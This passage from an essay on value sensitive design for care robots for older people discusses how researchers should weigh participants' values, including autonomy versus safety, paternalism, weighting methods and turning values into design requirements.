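The tension between individuality and privacy is a good reason to name individuality separately. A robot needs personal information to hold a personal conversation, and a designer might overlook this if the framework mentioned only "care". A bystander and a relative both suggested that the robot should pick up topics during the conversation instead of drawing on a stored biography. The bystander said it would be irritating if the robot knew where she lived without her having told it. She could still agree that the robot should treat people as individuals while rejecting the proposal that had led the researchers to that value.

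### Why the ACCOMPANY researchers left their framework alone

Draper and Sorell thought their framework needed to be operationalised rather than revised, above all in how a robot is first introduced into someone's home. Their project report explains their reasoning further and discusses some possible changes.

Draper and Sorell first considered whether cost-effectiveness should be another value, because participants had raised it. They answered that it would be a consideration anyway for publicly funded robots, and that not all robots will be publicly funded. This is a little too quick, because a value can matter in some settings and not in others. But their answer does suggest that cost is a condition any project has to meet, whatever its values.

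A separate evaluation in France suggested that users might come to see the robot as a sort of pet, and that looking after it might give them responsibilities like those of a dog owner. Draper and Sorell proposed letting users help with simple maintenance, so that they would provide some care for the robot as well as receive care from it. They treated this as a design feature, but it might also point to a missing value. All six values concern what an older person can do, avoid or enjoy, and none concerns being needed by somebody else. The maker of the Hyodol doll built its whole character around the wish to be needed. The French evidence was too tentative to justify adding a seventh value immediately, but a further scenario about caring for the robot would have been worth writing.

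Draper and Sorell also noticed that the framework could be read as supporting an older person's choices even when these make her more dependent and so burden her carers or the welfare state. In the main article they say that informal carers' interests should play some part in the negotiations before a robot is installed. This helps, but the list of values still doesn't include those interests.

The difference from the Swiss study is probably due largely to method. Draper and Sorell coded autonomy broadly, which left fewer remarks that didn't fit an existing value. Zhong and Schmiedel had 14 fairly narrow definitions and told their second coder to suggest additions. They also asked staff about their own work with the robot, which is how they heard about collaboration and efficiency. Neither count of new values, eight or zero, directly measures how many of the participants' values the researchers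 had missed.

### Was putting safety first a revision?

The most serious challenge to the conclusion that the framework needs no revision comes from the case of Louis's falls, where participants generally put his safety above his wish to avoid alerts. Draper and Sorell describe their framework as "the six values plus a weighting of their relative importance", and in that weighting autonomy overrides the other values. If participants were right to put safety first here, the weighting has changed, and so has the framework as Draper and Sorell describe it.

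Draper and Sorell have a good answer, which can be pieced together from the project report. They say their original proposal already placed safety from serious harm nearly as high as autonomy. No benefit is likely to outweigh life-threatening harm, and an incapacitating injury makes a person more dependent, which can limit her later choices. On this view, the focus groups only helped to show where the threshold lies. The report also argues that a person who knowingly accepts a robot with certain fixed rules has made an autonomous choice. If Louis agreed to fall alerts in order to have the robot, an alert he dislikes at the time still carries out his earlier decision.

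This answer is largely convincing, but "nearly as high" still ranks autonomy highest, and participants did not make the alert depend on Louis's earlier consent. Draper and Sorell also extend the exception beyond falls, suggesting that the robot should raise an alarm if a user's failure to take medicine becomes dangerous.

It therefore seems more accurate to call this a small revision of the order of values, with autonomy first except where there is a risk of serious physical harm. An engineer who had read only that autonomy overrides the other values might let Louis switch the alerts off. Knowing the exception would prevent this, so it should appear in the framework itself, where the next design team will see it.

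### Did users reveal the value of connectedness?

A common argument for consulting users is that some values come to light only when researchers ask. Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2025) give connectedness as an example in *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*. They cite a study of embodied conversational agents (animated characters that talk) and say this value emerged only when researchers consulted potential users.

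The original study gives weaker support. In *I felt her company*, Loveys, Hiko and colleagues (2022) collected written answers from 197 adults in the community to two open questions, one about what helped or hindered closeness to the agent and one about what helped or hindered seeking emotional support from it. The researchers had named closeness before anyone answered, and they were already familiar with the subject. Loveys and several colleagues had reported a related trial (2021) in which, according to its ANZCTR trial registry entry, participants did a structured conversation exercise called the Relationship Closeness Induction Task.

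The 197 adults' answers showed what closeness might depend on. Two raters independently drew categories from the answers: the agent's appearance, its conversational ability, its efforts to build rapport, and program errors. Willingness to seek support also depended on features particular to a machine, such as privacy, and on whether people preferred human support. These findings are useful to a designer, but most of them concern ways to achieve a value that the researchers had chosen.

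Some of it is also dated, because the character in the related trial spoke pre-written lines in recorded clips, and agents that use current language models converse much better. People may well still prefer human support. More generally, a care-robot team should check its interview guide before reporting that participants raised a new value. If the guide contains the word "closeness", participants' talk of closeness is weak evidence that they raised the value themselves.

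Answers to direct questions about values may also be partly a way of presenting oneself, as Cooper suggests in *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024). In the interviews Cooper analysed, many designers justified their values by explaining where these came from, but had difficulty saying how the values influenced their decisions. The same could happen when a carer picks the "empathy" card in front of a researcher. An account of what she did the last time a resident refused to get up would be better evidence of her values.

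### Values as hypotheses

If interviews can't settle what people value, a team needs another reason to change its framework or leave it alone. In *Values as hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) offer one based on John Dewey's philosophy. They argue that values remain hypothetical until designers confirm them through action. They reject both the view that values are unchangeable truths and the view that values merely express an individual's or group's preferences.

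*Values as Hypotheses* criticizes a common two-step approach to design, in which researchers first try to understand values better and then apply them. The problem, according to the summary on its University of Washington page, is that the same value can be valuable in one design and not in another. Designers should therefore start from a problematic situation and ask what action it calls for. A value helps them work out what is wrong and what to try.

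"Autonomy matters" is too general to test with Edith's robot, but the team can test the hypothesis that respecting her autonomy means leaving after she has refused twice. A month later, Edith might say she felt the robot had given up on her. The team would then have a reason to change what it means by autonomy, perhaps to include the plans she made in the morning as well as her mood at three o'clock.

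The comparison with science has limits. A physicist can drop a hypothesis that fails, but a team shouldn't drop privacy because nobody complained about the camera. People may not know what it records, or may be afraid to object. What would count as confirmation is also unclear. If Edith walks more, that supports the claim that reminders work, but somebody still has to judge whether they were a decent way to treat her. The comparison is most useful as a reason to keep definitions and priorities open to correction. Interviews supply hypotheses, and use of the robot provides a harder test.

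### Four questions about a possible new value

The following questions can help a team decide what to do with a remark that doesn't seem to fit its framework. They are a practical proposal, not an established method.

1. **Is it a value or a means?** Residents in the Swiss home wanted the robot to overtake them on the left. If they could feel just as safe with a robot that passed on the right, few would presumably mind, so this is a rule that serves safety. A useful follow-up question is whether the person would still want the thing if its purpose could be achieved in some other way. Some things are both. People want privacy for its own sake and also because it protects them from gossip.

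2. **Does an existing definition cover it?** The team should compare the remark with the definition, because the same word can hide different concerns. Felber and colleagues describe Swiss interviews in which some people thought that Paro, the robotic seal, was an affront to older people's dignity because it was childish. Another participant preferred a nice robot to an unpleasant human carer, which Felber and colleagues also connect with dignity. A framework that defined dignity only as not being treated like a child would cover the first concern and miss the second.

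3. **Would it change a design choice?** The team should try to name a feature, rule or staff duty that would be different if the framework included the value. If nobody can, the value may still be real, but it won't guide this project.

4. **Did it recur across groups?** Recurrence makes it less likely that a value reflects one person's taste or one coder's habit. But some concerns are visible only from one position. Only carers and therapists mentioned efficiency, and they are the people who would have to enter the robot's assignments. If a value comes from a single group or person, the team can take it to the others and ask what they think before deciding.

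Adding a value is only one of six possible outcomes.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No definition covers the concern, and it would change the design | Collaboration, for a robot that works between carers and therapists |
| Split | One value covers concerns that need different designs | Privacy, which in the Swiss home concerned personal information, entry to rooms and unwanted contact with the robot |
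| Redefine | The value is right but its definition is too narrow or too broad | Trust, if residents expect confidentiality as well as reliability |
| Reorder | People accept the values but rank them differently in a conflict | Safety before autonomy after a serious fall |
| Limit the scope | The framework suits only some people or places | Autonomy first, for people at home who can make their own decisions |
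| Leave alone | The remark concerns a means, a practical condition or a matter of taste | Overtaking on the left |

The remark about Edith's neighbour would probably lead to a new definition of "social connectedness". If Edith would want company even on days when she found walking easy, company is more than a means of getting her to exercise. Sorell and Draper's definition covers regular contact with friends, which a weekly telephone call would satisfy. Adding shared activities would give the designers a reason to let the robot invite the neighbour. Edith isn't the only person with this kind of concern, as one woman wanted singing with Ommie, the breathing robot, to be something she and her partner did together.

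### Cost, individuality and perceived control

**Cost** is usually a means or a practical condition, since few people want a robot to be cheap for its own sake. But a remark about cost can reflect another concern, so the interviewer should ask what the money would otherwise pay for, or who would go without. Somebody who answers "another hour with my carer" is worried about human contact, which social connectedness may already cover. Somebody who says that her neighbour could never afford a robot is talking about fairness, which is missing from the ACCOMPANY framework and could change how a health authority distributes its robots. If such answers recurred, the team should add fairness to the framework, but it can leave cost itself in the budget.

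Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which focus groups of carers and care recipients produced ten "social values", including considerations of cost and benefit. Treating economic considerations as values makes sense for judging what robots do for society as a whole, but it is less helpful for deciding how a robot should speak to one person, such as Edith.

Individuality passes the first question, because people generally want others to treat them as particular persons even when a standard routine would get them to therapy on time. The second question, whether existing values already cover it, is harder. Autonomy covers the choices a resident makes, but not a robot that slows down because it detects that she is tired. Competence, which Zhong and Schmiedel defined as the ability to act to meet other people's needs, covers some of this, but it doesn't imply that those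 needs differ from person to person. Adding individuality would clearly change the design, because the robot would need adjustable speed, several ways of encouraging people and some means of learning about them. Residents, carers and therapists all raised the concern in some form.

Adding individuality to the 14 values was therefore justified. Given the same remarks, a team using van Wynsberghe's framework might do better to expand the definitions of attentiveness and reciprocity, which already involve noticing what a particular person needs and adjusting to her response.

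**Perceived control** is the most difficult of the three. Zhong and Schmiedel define it as being able to determine or influence important events or situations. Carers and therapists wanted the robot to notify them when something went wrong, such as a resident refusing therapy, so they could step in. For them, control is partly a means of looking after residents. But staff also have to answer for what happens, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a machine they can't correct, so they also have a claim to control that doesn't depend on its benefit to residents.

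Neither autonomy nor responsibility fully covers this concern. The autonomy card was about achieving one's own goals, and the responsibility card described a duty without mentioning the power to carry it out. The concern affects the design substantially, since staff would need alerts and a way to take over. It came up in two groups. There were also difficulties with Pepper in a British care home, where staff used the robot more once they could set it up themselves, which suggests that the concern isn't confined to Switzerland.

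The name is misleading, though, because a button that did nothing might give a nurse the *perception* of control, and she would be justifiably angry when she found out. The definition refers to actually influencing events, so "staff control" would be a better name for what carers and therapists wanted. Zhong and Schmiedel also say that a resident who wanted the robot to ask permission before entering needed control over his personal space. That need belongs under privacy or autonomy. Combining it with staff control would hide the fact that more control for staff can mean less for residents. It is probably best to add staff control as a new value and leave the resident's concern under the existing values that cover it.

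### Why counts mislead, and why lists need pruning

Counting how often people mention each value doesn't settle such questions, because people may give priority to a value they mention less often than others. In Zhong and Schmiedel's count, competence came first, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy well below them. Yet when a resident's refusal conflicted with what others thought was good for her, all the groups agreed that her autonomy should prevail.

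A likely explanation, given by Zhong and Schmiedel, is that safety was relevant throughout the robot's work, whereas autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy. Participants chose cards separately for each of the six tasks, so a value that mattered in every task had six chances of being chosen, compared with one chance for a value that was decisive in a single task. The numbers also depend on who took part, since there were eight carers but only five residents. Individuality came second although it had no card, so its position depends heavily on how the coders interpreted participants' answers.

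Formal rankings have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues asked experts from care services and the robot industry to rank the ten values from their focus groups. The experts placed technological innovation near the top and autonomy lower down. Care recipients might have ranked the values differently.

Counts are still useful for deciding what to look into. If staff constantly mention efficiency and residents never do, the team should ask residents what they think of a more efficient robot. If a value comes up only once, the team can reread the remark before dismissing it. Only three people raised the relatives' objection to storing family information, but nobody else was as well placed to do so.

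A team that treats every remark as a possible new value has the opposite problem, because its list keeps growing. A list of 22 values contains 231 pairs that might conflict, compared with 15 for six values and ten for five. Designers are unlikely to consider 231 pairs before deciding something like how a robot should knock on a door. A long list also makes almost any decision easy to defend, because the designer can find a value on it to justify what they already wanted to do.

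Grouping values, as Zhong and Schmiedel did, reduces their number but can hide what participants said. An engineer who sees only the heading "trust" may work on reliability and overlook that carers want to be able to step in. It is safer to use a short list of main values whose definitions include the more specific concerns. Whenever the team adds a main value, it can check whether two others should be merged or one removed. Values that protect people who were not consulted, or that the law requires, should stay even if no participant mentions them.

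The team can check whether each of the remaining values has affected a design choice. If a value hasn't, the team can move it from the framework to a separate record, noting who raised it and why. Humour might go there for now, since only one bystander proposed it. If residents who have had the robot for three months start telling it jokes, the team can return humour to the framework.

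## How much participants' views should count when values conflict

Interviews and focus groups show what participants approve of, but the team still has to decide whether the participants are right. It can hardly avoid that question when they approve of something the team thinks is wrong.

### Approving of a trick

The ACCOMPANY groups discussed Frank, who won't join an online fishing forum. A French participant suggested that Frank's daughter pretend to press the wrong button on the robot so that he would come across the forum and perhaps take an interest. According to Draper and Sorell, all three kinds of group seemed to regard subterfuge as a legitimate way of persuading someone.

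The trick is wrong by Draper and Sorell's own account of autonomy. They define persuasion as bringing about a willing change of attitude, either by argument or by letting people see something for themselves. Frank would see the forum for himself, but under false pretences, and moral philosophers usually hold that deliberate deception undermines autonomy.

Frank has never tried the forum, and many participants thought it fair to pressure someone for a limited time so that he could make an informed choice. Draper and Sorell call this "autonomy-promoting paternalism" and think it might be acceptable. But it only justifies getting Frank to look at the forum, which his daughter could do openly by asking him to give it ten minutes for her sake.

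Draper and Sorell treated participants' respect for older people's choices as support for their framework, but they did not change the framework to permit trickery. Although this can look like counting only the answers they liked, it is defensible if they were judging the reasons behind the answers rather than the number of people who gave them, as they clearly were in places. For example, they sided with the one French participant who compared the screen to the telephone, against the many who doubted that online friendships are real. They also disagreed with participants who thought it dreadful for a robot to push someone through painful exercises. In their view, this can be permissible, as it is for a physiotherapist, if the person has agreed to both the aim and the method.

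### What users' judgements can settle

One view is that users' judgements should settle value conflicts, since users have to live with the robot. Philosophers are not an obvious substitute, because they disagree too. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reports that value sensitive design (VSD) adopts no ethical theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". Felber and colleagues add that designers already understand older people poorly, so settling conflicts by theory risks pushing older people's values aside again.

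This view is most convincing when people are talking about their own lives. If Edith says she would rather be nagged than left alone, that is a very good reason for her robot to nag her. The ACCOMPANY participants were mostly giving opinions about how other people may treat Frank, which they had no special authority to decide. Even if many of them approve of tricking him, their approval is not his consent. A team that codes transcripts should therefore record whether each remark concerns the speaker's own treatment or somebody else's. A participant who said "my daughter can trick me any time she likes" would have come much closer to giving permission, though only for herself.

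Another view treats users' judgements as evidence, which a team should balance against principles until the two fit. The philosopher John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Researchers in empirical ethics, who combine moral argument with data on what people think, can apply the method to interviews and focus groups in four steps:

1. Collect considered judgements, meaning those that people hold when they are calm, know the facts and have little to gain from the answer.
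2. Look for principles that would explain these judgements.
3. Find the places where a judgement and a principle clash.
4. Revise whichever has the weaker support, then check whether the revision causes new clashes.

In Frank's case, participants' approval of trickery clashes with the principle that one shouldn't deceive competent adults. Draper and Sorell suggest asking whether a restriction on an older person's behaviour would also be justifiable to a middle-aged adult. Presumably few people would let a relative rig a 45-year-old's computer to find him friends. If participants withdrew their approval after considering that comparison, the team could keep the principle and drop their original judgement. In the case of Louis's falls, the principle has to give way, because a serious injury would leave him with fewer choices.

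Reflective equilibrium has well-known weaknesses. Two sensible people can reach different equilibria without either being able to show that the other made a mistake. A set of beliefs can also be coherent but prejudiced throughout, for example in a place where nearly everyone expects old people to be managed. In robot projects, researchers also tend to adjust the beliefs themselves after the participants have gone home. They could instead ask the participants which of the conflicting beliefs they would give up.

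### Does VSD need an ethical theory?

On a stricter view, users' judgements inform an ethical theory but cannot override it. Noëmi Manders-Huits made an influential case for bringing in theory in *What Values in Design?* (2011), arguing that VSD has no method for distinguishing moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren developed her argument in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018). VSD's founders had claimed that people everywhere hold certain values. Jacobs and Huldtgren reply that even if this is true, it doesn't follow that people ought to hold them, or that designers know what to do when two of them conflict. They use the term "naturalistic fallacy" for any step from what people value to what is right. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* repeats the complaint that VSD lets stakeholders' values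 lead without questioning whether they ought to.

Jacobs and Huldtgren then ask what sort of theory would help. A general principle, such as "do whatever produces the most happiness", is too vague to determine how often a robot may remind Edith to walk. Reasoning from one case to another requires some principle for choosing the right comparison, since a designer who compares the robot to a physiotherapist will allow more reminders than one who compares it to an alarm clock.

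They prefer a mid-level theory, a small group of principles for a particular field, such as those used in biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on such principles, which matters in a design team with mixed backgrounds. The team then spells out who should do what, when and how under each principle. For example, "respect autonomy" might become "after two refusals, the robot leaves Edith alone until tomorrow".

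Specification does not remove the need for judgement. The same team might specify "do good" as "the robot keeps encouraging Edith until she has walked once that day", and would then have two reasonable rules that can't both be followed. Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people weigh such rules differently. Sorell and Draper's six values already form a mid-level framework with an order of priority, but people could still disagree about when a fall is serious enough to override Louis's wishes.

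Felber and colleagues object that choosing a theory can be as arbitrary as choosing a value. The objection has some force, because Jacobs and Huldtgren let each team pick its own theory, and a team that wanted fall alerts could pick one that favours them. But they would also make the team name its principles at the start and justify them from the ethical literature, so a critic could at least see what the team had done. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept Manders-Huits's demand for a clear method but don't rely on a single theory. To understand the values in care, they draw on care ethics, virtue ethics, the liberal tradition and the capability approach, which concerns what people are actually able to do and be.

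The contrast between values and whims also needs care, because letting competent adults act on their whims is a large part of respecting their autonomy. Edith's wish to stay in her chair this afternoon may well be a whim of this kind. A theory is more useful for limiting what people may do to each other. It gives a team grounds for refusing to build the wrong-button trick, however popular it is, but they can't use it to work out whether Edith would like music with her exercises.

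### Preferences shaped by low expectations

Even people's judgements about their own lives can mislead, because they may reflect adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. Jon Elster, the philosopher who made the idea well known, illustrated it with the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Draper and Sorell warn against mistaking such preferences for autonomous wishes.

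Frank says he is too old to make new friends. He may like his life as it is, or he may have stopped hoping for anything better. A designer can't tell which from the transcript.

Adaptive preferences can make people too keen on robots as well as too reluctant. The older person in the Swiss interviews who preferred a nice robot, Pepper, to an unpleasant carer also complained that many nursing-home staff were there only for the money. That preference is at least as much a complaint about care as a vote for Pepper. *Social Values of Care Robots* (Kim, Park and Ryu, 2022), a Korean study, quotes participants who expected to feel less ashamed and less sorry when asking a robot for help. The relief would be real, but it might matter less to them if human carers had more time and made asking easier.

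People may also resist robots because they have too little human contact. Draper and Sorell cite estimates from 2014 that more than a million older people in the UK went over a month without seeing or speaking to family, friends or neighbours. They suggest that for some, being troublesome may be the only way to get attention. Such a person might reject a robot that fetches things, since she would lose her reason to call a neighbour.

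Accepting something one dislikes does not always reflect an adaptive preference. Draper and Sorell compare a user who accepts a robot with some unwanted rules to somebody who accepts a car on condition that he gives the neighbours lifts. He accepts because he has decided that the car is worth giving the lifts, not because he has lowered his hopes.

A team can easily abuse the idea of adaptive preferences by calling any answer it dislikes adaptive. A fairer approach is to improve the options and ask again. The interviewer could ask the person who preferred Pepper to imagine a kind carer with half an hour to spare. Better still, the care home could provide one for a few weeks. If she still prefers the robot, the team should believe her, and if she changes her mind, the team has learned that she wants better care. Neither possibility justifies overruling her in the meantime.

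### Who does the weighing

Some teams try to rank values numerically. Kim and colleagues used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people compare values two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. In an invented example, Edith says that autonomy is twice as important to her as safety and four times as important as company, and that safety is twice as important as company.

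| | Autonomy | Safety | Company | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Safety | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Company | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Each row shows how one value compares with all three. To get the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in the row and takes the cube root. For autonomy, 1 × 2 × 4 is 8, and the cube root is 2. The three means add up to 3.5, and dividing each by 3.5 gives the weights.

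Edith's answers are perfectly consistent, because two times two is four. Real participants' answers often aren't, so analysts calculate a consistency ratio. Kim and colleagues accepted ratios under 0.2 and encouraged some participants whose answers might not meet that standard to revise them.

Suppose Edith's daughter says that safety is four times as important as autonomy and twice as important as company. Her weights are 0.57 for safety, 0.29 for company and 0.14 for autonomy. If the team averages her weights with Edith's, safety comes first with 0.43, and autonomy, Edith's first priority, drops to second with 0.36. This happens because the team gave her daughter an equal say in how Edith lives.

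In January 2022, the Korean researchers interviewed 24 care recipients and caregivers. The nine care recipients were five older people and four people with disabilities, three of whom were bedridden. Before the interviews, participants watched a ten-minute video of robots that help with moving, eating, using the toilet and preventing pressure ulcers. In August, 13 experts compared ten values the researchers had drawn from the interviews. The experts were people who knew care robots well, experienced staff from care facilities, and government officials. "Autonomy and needs", meaning that a robot accommodates the care recipient's autonomy, needs and expectations, came last.

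The method explains much of autonomy's low weight, so that weight is weak evidence that the experts cared little about autonomy. The researchers arranged the values in a tree with three main branches, for social, innovative and economic values. The social branch divided into labour and health, with three values each, while the other two branches had only two values each. To get a value's final weight, the analyst multiplies the weights along its branch, so a value that shares its branch with many others starts with a smaller share. The last column below shows the weights the tree would produce if the experts had judged everything equally important.

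| Value | Experts' weight | Weight if all were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Labour- and health-related benefits | 0.196 | 0.167 |
| Technology innovation | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Providing essential care | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Competent caregiving | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Independent living | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Security in the workplace | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Function, health and safety | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| Organisational innovation | 0.068 | 0.167 |
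| Development and management costs | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Autonomy and needs | 0.065 | 0.056 |

Experts with no preferences would have given technology innovation three times the weight of autonomy, which is about the ratio that Kim and colleagues found. The experts gave autonomy slightly more than an equal share, and gave costs and organisational innovation much less. They still placed autonomy below the five other social values. Within the health group, where a direct comparison is possible, the difference was modest, with autonomy receiving 0.302, against 0.345 for independent living and 0.353 for function, health and safety.

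The study shows that whoever draws the tree can influence the result more than the people who make the comparisons. A team using AHP should therefore calculate the equal-preference weights before interpreting the results. It should also report each group's weights separately, so readers can see whether the people receiving care disagree with everyone else.

Simple voting does not solve the problem either. Suppose Edith ranks autonomy first, then safety, then company; her daughter ranks safety first, then company, then autonomy; and her physiotherapist ranks company first, then autonomy, then safety. A majority then prefers autonomy to safety, safety to company, and company to autonomy, so no value wins overall. Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A team still has to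 decide whose view matters most on which question.

### Redesign, dams and flows

It is often better to look for a design that makes ranking the values unnecessary. Felber and colleagues explain that VSD researchers like to frame a clash as a value tension because this encourages them to seek a solution that preserves both values. In the Swiss interviews, a professional carer resented spending so much time measuring blood pressure and blood sugar, while an older person feared losing those visits because they were among "the few contacts you still have with a human being". Felber and colleagues suggest letting a machine take the measurements and committing the carer to spend the time saved on something hands-on, such as exercising with the person.

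The solution depends on that commitment. Felber and colleagues note earlier research in which economic values tended to take priority when they conflicted with others, and a manager may be tempted to use the ten minutes saved for another client. It would therefore be wise for the older person to have the commitment in writing.

Redesign has its own drawbacks. Some older people find a cheerful robot childish, while others want it to be friendlier than their present carers. Felber and colleagues consider giving the robot several personalities to choose from, which would suit both groups. But this would make the robot more expensive and complicated, and carers already worry that robots will add to their work.

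If no design serves everyone, a team can at least find out which options people can't accept. Miller, Friedman and colleagues (2007) developed a method called value dams and flows while working on software that a company's staff used to work together. A dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, even if they are few, and the designers remove it. A flow is a feature that many stakeholders like, and the designers give it prominence among the remaining options.

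Suppose a team asks 40 residents, relatives and staff about three features of an exercise robot. The team treats any feature that four or more people strongly object to as a "value dam", meaning a feature that designers should try to avoid.

| Feature | Like it | Strongly object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every refusal to the family | 24 | 5 | Dam: remove |
| Plays the resident's favourite music | 22 | 0 | Flow: feature it |
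| Counts steps aloud | 9 | 1 | Optional |

The reports would have won a simple vote. The dam protects the five people who strongly object, which is valuable if they are the residents whose refusals the robot would report. But the result depends on the threshold, and the reports would have stayed if it had been six objections. Since residents may be a small minority of those surveyed, the team could set a separate threshold for them.

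The method also fails when people strongly object to both acting and not acting. Some would be appalled by a robot that calls for help against Louis's wishes, and others by one that leaves him on the floor. Both options would be dammed, but the robot has to take one of them. Counting objections also doesn't show whether the reasons behind them are good.

No single method is likely to be enough. According to an abstract on conflicting values from Delft Design for Values, three of the methods it covers help in some respects but don't produce one best solution. The recommendation there is to combine several methods. A sensible order would be to redesign first, then remove what some people can't accept, and then weigh what is left.

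VSD researchers also suggest waiting, because someone may have a new idea or people's values may change. This is reasonable for a feature the team can add later. But waiting keeps the current arrangement in place, so the team should ask who is doing badly under it.

### Committing when options are on a par

Sometimes two options remain that can't be compared on a common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang says such options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. For example, one robot might be respectful but reserved and another warm but rather childish. If they were exactly equal, a small discount on one would settle the choice, but if they are on a par, it might not.

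In such cases, Chang argues, people can create a reason by committing to one of the options. These voluntarist reasons become available "when our given reasons have run out". Felber and colleagues apply the idea to the disagreement over cheerful robots, which they see as a clash between two ideas of dignity. Because designers can't measure one kind of dignity against the other, Felber and colleagues suggest that they consider which design is more practical, easier to reverse and fairer in how it distributes benefits and burdens. Designers might, for example, prefer changes to the software because these are easier to undo than changes to the robot's body. They should then explain their reasoning, monitor the results and be prepared to revise the decision.

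This is good advice, but the examples don't quite match the theory. Reversibility and fairness are ordinary reasons for choosing a design, and they existed before anyone committed to anything. If either settles the matter, the options were not on a par once the designers had considered everything relevant. A better example of a voluntarist reason would be a nursing home's commitment that no person or machine will talk to residents like children. Another good home might commit itself to playfulness. The staff of each home would then have a reason for choosing one robot that the staff of the other home lack.

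Deciding whose commitment counts is harder. Felber and colleagues would generally give precedence to older people, as the main intended users. Chang's theory also supports this. If a reason comes from an act of will, it is hard to see how a designer's will could create a reason for Edith. When the choice mainly affects her, the designer should leave it to her. When a whole nursing home must share one robot, residents should at least help decide what the home commits to.

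A team should also be slow to declare options on a par, because the label would be convenient for anyone tired of arguing. For example, tricking Frank and asking him openly are not on a par, because there is a good reason against the trick and his daughter can achieve much the same without it.

### Paternalism and the case for a safety exception

In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) discusses ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who get some public help at home but can make their own decisions. She argues that robots for such people should never act paternalistically, even when their choices conflict with their own good. She follows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin in defining paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own welfare, interests or values.

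She gives three reasons. First, the users are competent, and older people already face prejudice about their ability to decide. Second, a robot lacks the kind of relationship that can make paternalism acceptable. Here she draws on Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues that a parent may stop a child from eating too many sweets but a stranger in the street may not. On Ho's argument, Edith's robot has no standing to interfere if she salts her food against medical advice, though her daughter might have some, and even that is debatable. Third, a robot should not replace the relatives and professionals around its user, who can deal with the difficult cases themselves.

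This rule conflicts with the exception for serious falls that the ACCOMPANY participants wanted and Draper and Sorell support. But Draper and Sorell also think it can be unjustifiably paternalistic to stop older people from taking risks, and they criticise robotics research for putting safety above everything else.

Much of this disagreement is only apparent. If Louis is unconscious, he isn't refusing anything. If he agreed to the alerts beforehand, the robot is carrying out his decision. If the alert is partly for the sake of the daughters-in-law who have to nurse him after a long night on the floor, it isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, although it still needs a justification. Liedo's conclusion forbids paternalistic action "in the absence of human supervision", but she allows a robot to take part in paternalistic acts for which people are responsible, if those acts are justified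 by the usual standards for people. A robot that telephones a neighbour leaves the next decision to a person, unlike one that locks the front door.

A conflict remains if Louis is awake, never agreed to alerts and tells the robot to call nobody. Liedo's principle favours obeying him. That seems right for the first few minutes, and people would expect the same for a man of 45 who had slipped on the stairs. It becomes less convincing as the hours pass, because cold, pain or a blow to the head can affect a person's thinking, and a robot can't reliably tell whether Louis is still competent. Liedo's argument depends on Louis being competent, so calling someone to come and check is easier to defend than calling on the grounds that it is good for him. If the visitor finds that he is clear-headed and still refuses help, the visitor should take his refusal seriously.

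This argument supports only a narrow exception. It doesn't cover Louis's poker, Frank's forum or Edith's salt, because none of them involves an emergency in which nobody can check on the person. It also doesn't cover Edith's afternoon in the chair, because her physiotherapist can ask about it on the next visit, and Edith can say that she was tired or that it is none of the robot's business.

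## Turning the findings into design requirements

Before an engineer can program a robot to "respect Edith's refusal", somebody has to decide what counts as a refusal, how long the robot waits for an answer and when it may ask again. If the people who ran the interviews leave these decisions open, the engineer will make them, probably without noticing.

### From value to norm to requirement

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), Ibo van de Poel organised such decisions into a values hierarchy with three layers. The top layer contains values, the middle layer contains norms for what the design should achieve or avoid, and the bottom layer contains design requirements that are specific enough to test. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, the value of animal welfare leads to a norm of enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area per hen.

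Each layer of the hierarchy makes the one above it more specific, and each item exists for the sake of the one above it, as the floor area exists for the sake of living space. Checking these links is useful because a requirement with no norm above it may serve no purpose, and a value with nothing below it has no effect on the robot.

The team cannot deduce norms from a value, or design requirements from a norm. For Edith's robot, respecting autonomy could mean treating her refusal as final or holding her to the plan she made that morning. If the team chooses the first norm and allows two attempts a day, the engineers still have to decide whether silence is a refusal, since Edith may not have heard, and whether "I'm tired" means no or later. Each of these decisions changes how much say she has.

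A programmer who joins the team a year later will see a counter set to two but not the reason for it. For each step, the team should therefore record what it chose, the evidence for it, who decided and which alternative they rejected. Some choices will rest on interviews, some on trials and some on guesses, and a guess is much easier to change later if it was recorded as one.

### ACCOMPANY: requirements for the provider as well as the robot

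Some requirements apply to the organisation that supplies a robot. Many participants in the ACCOMPANY focus groups imagined that users had agreed to certain terms beforehand, and Draper and Sorell later worked out what such an agreement should contain. The council, housing association or health authority offering the robot would state its purposes, tell the older person what the robot can do, ask which functions she would find useful, and explain how she could refuse to cooperate or change her mind. Draper and Sorell want somebody to do this with each user individually and face to face.

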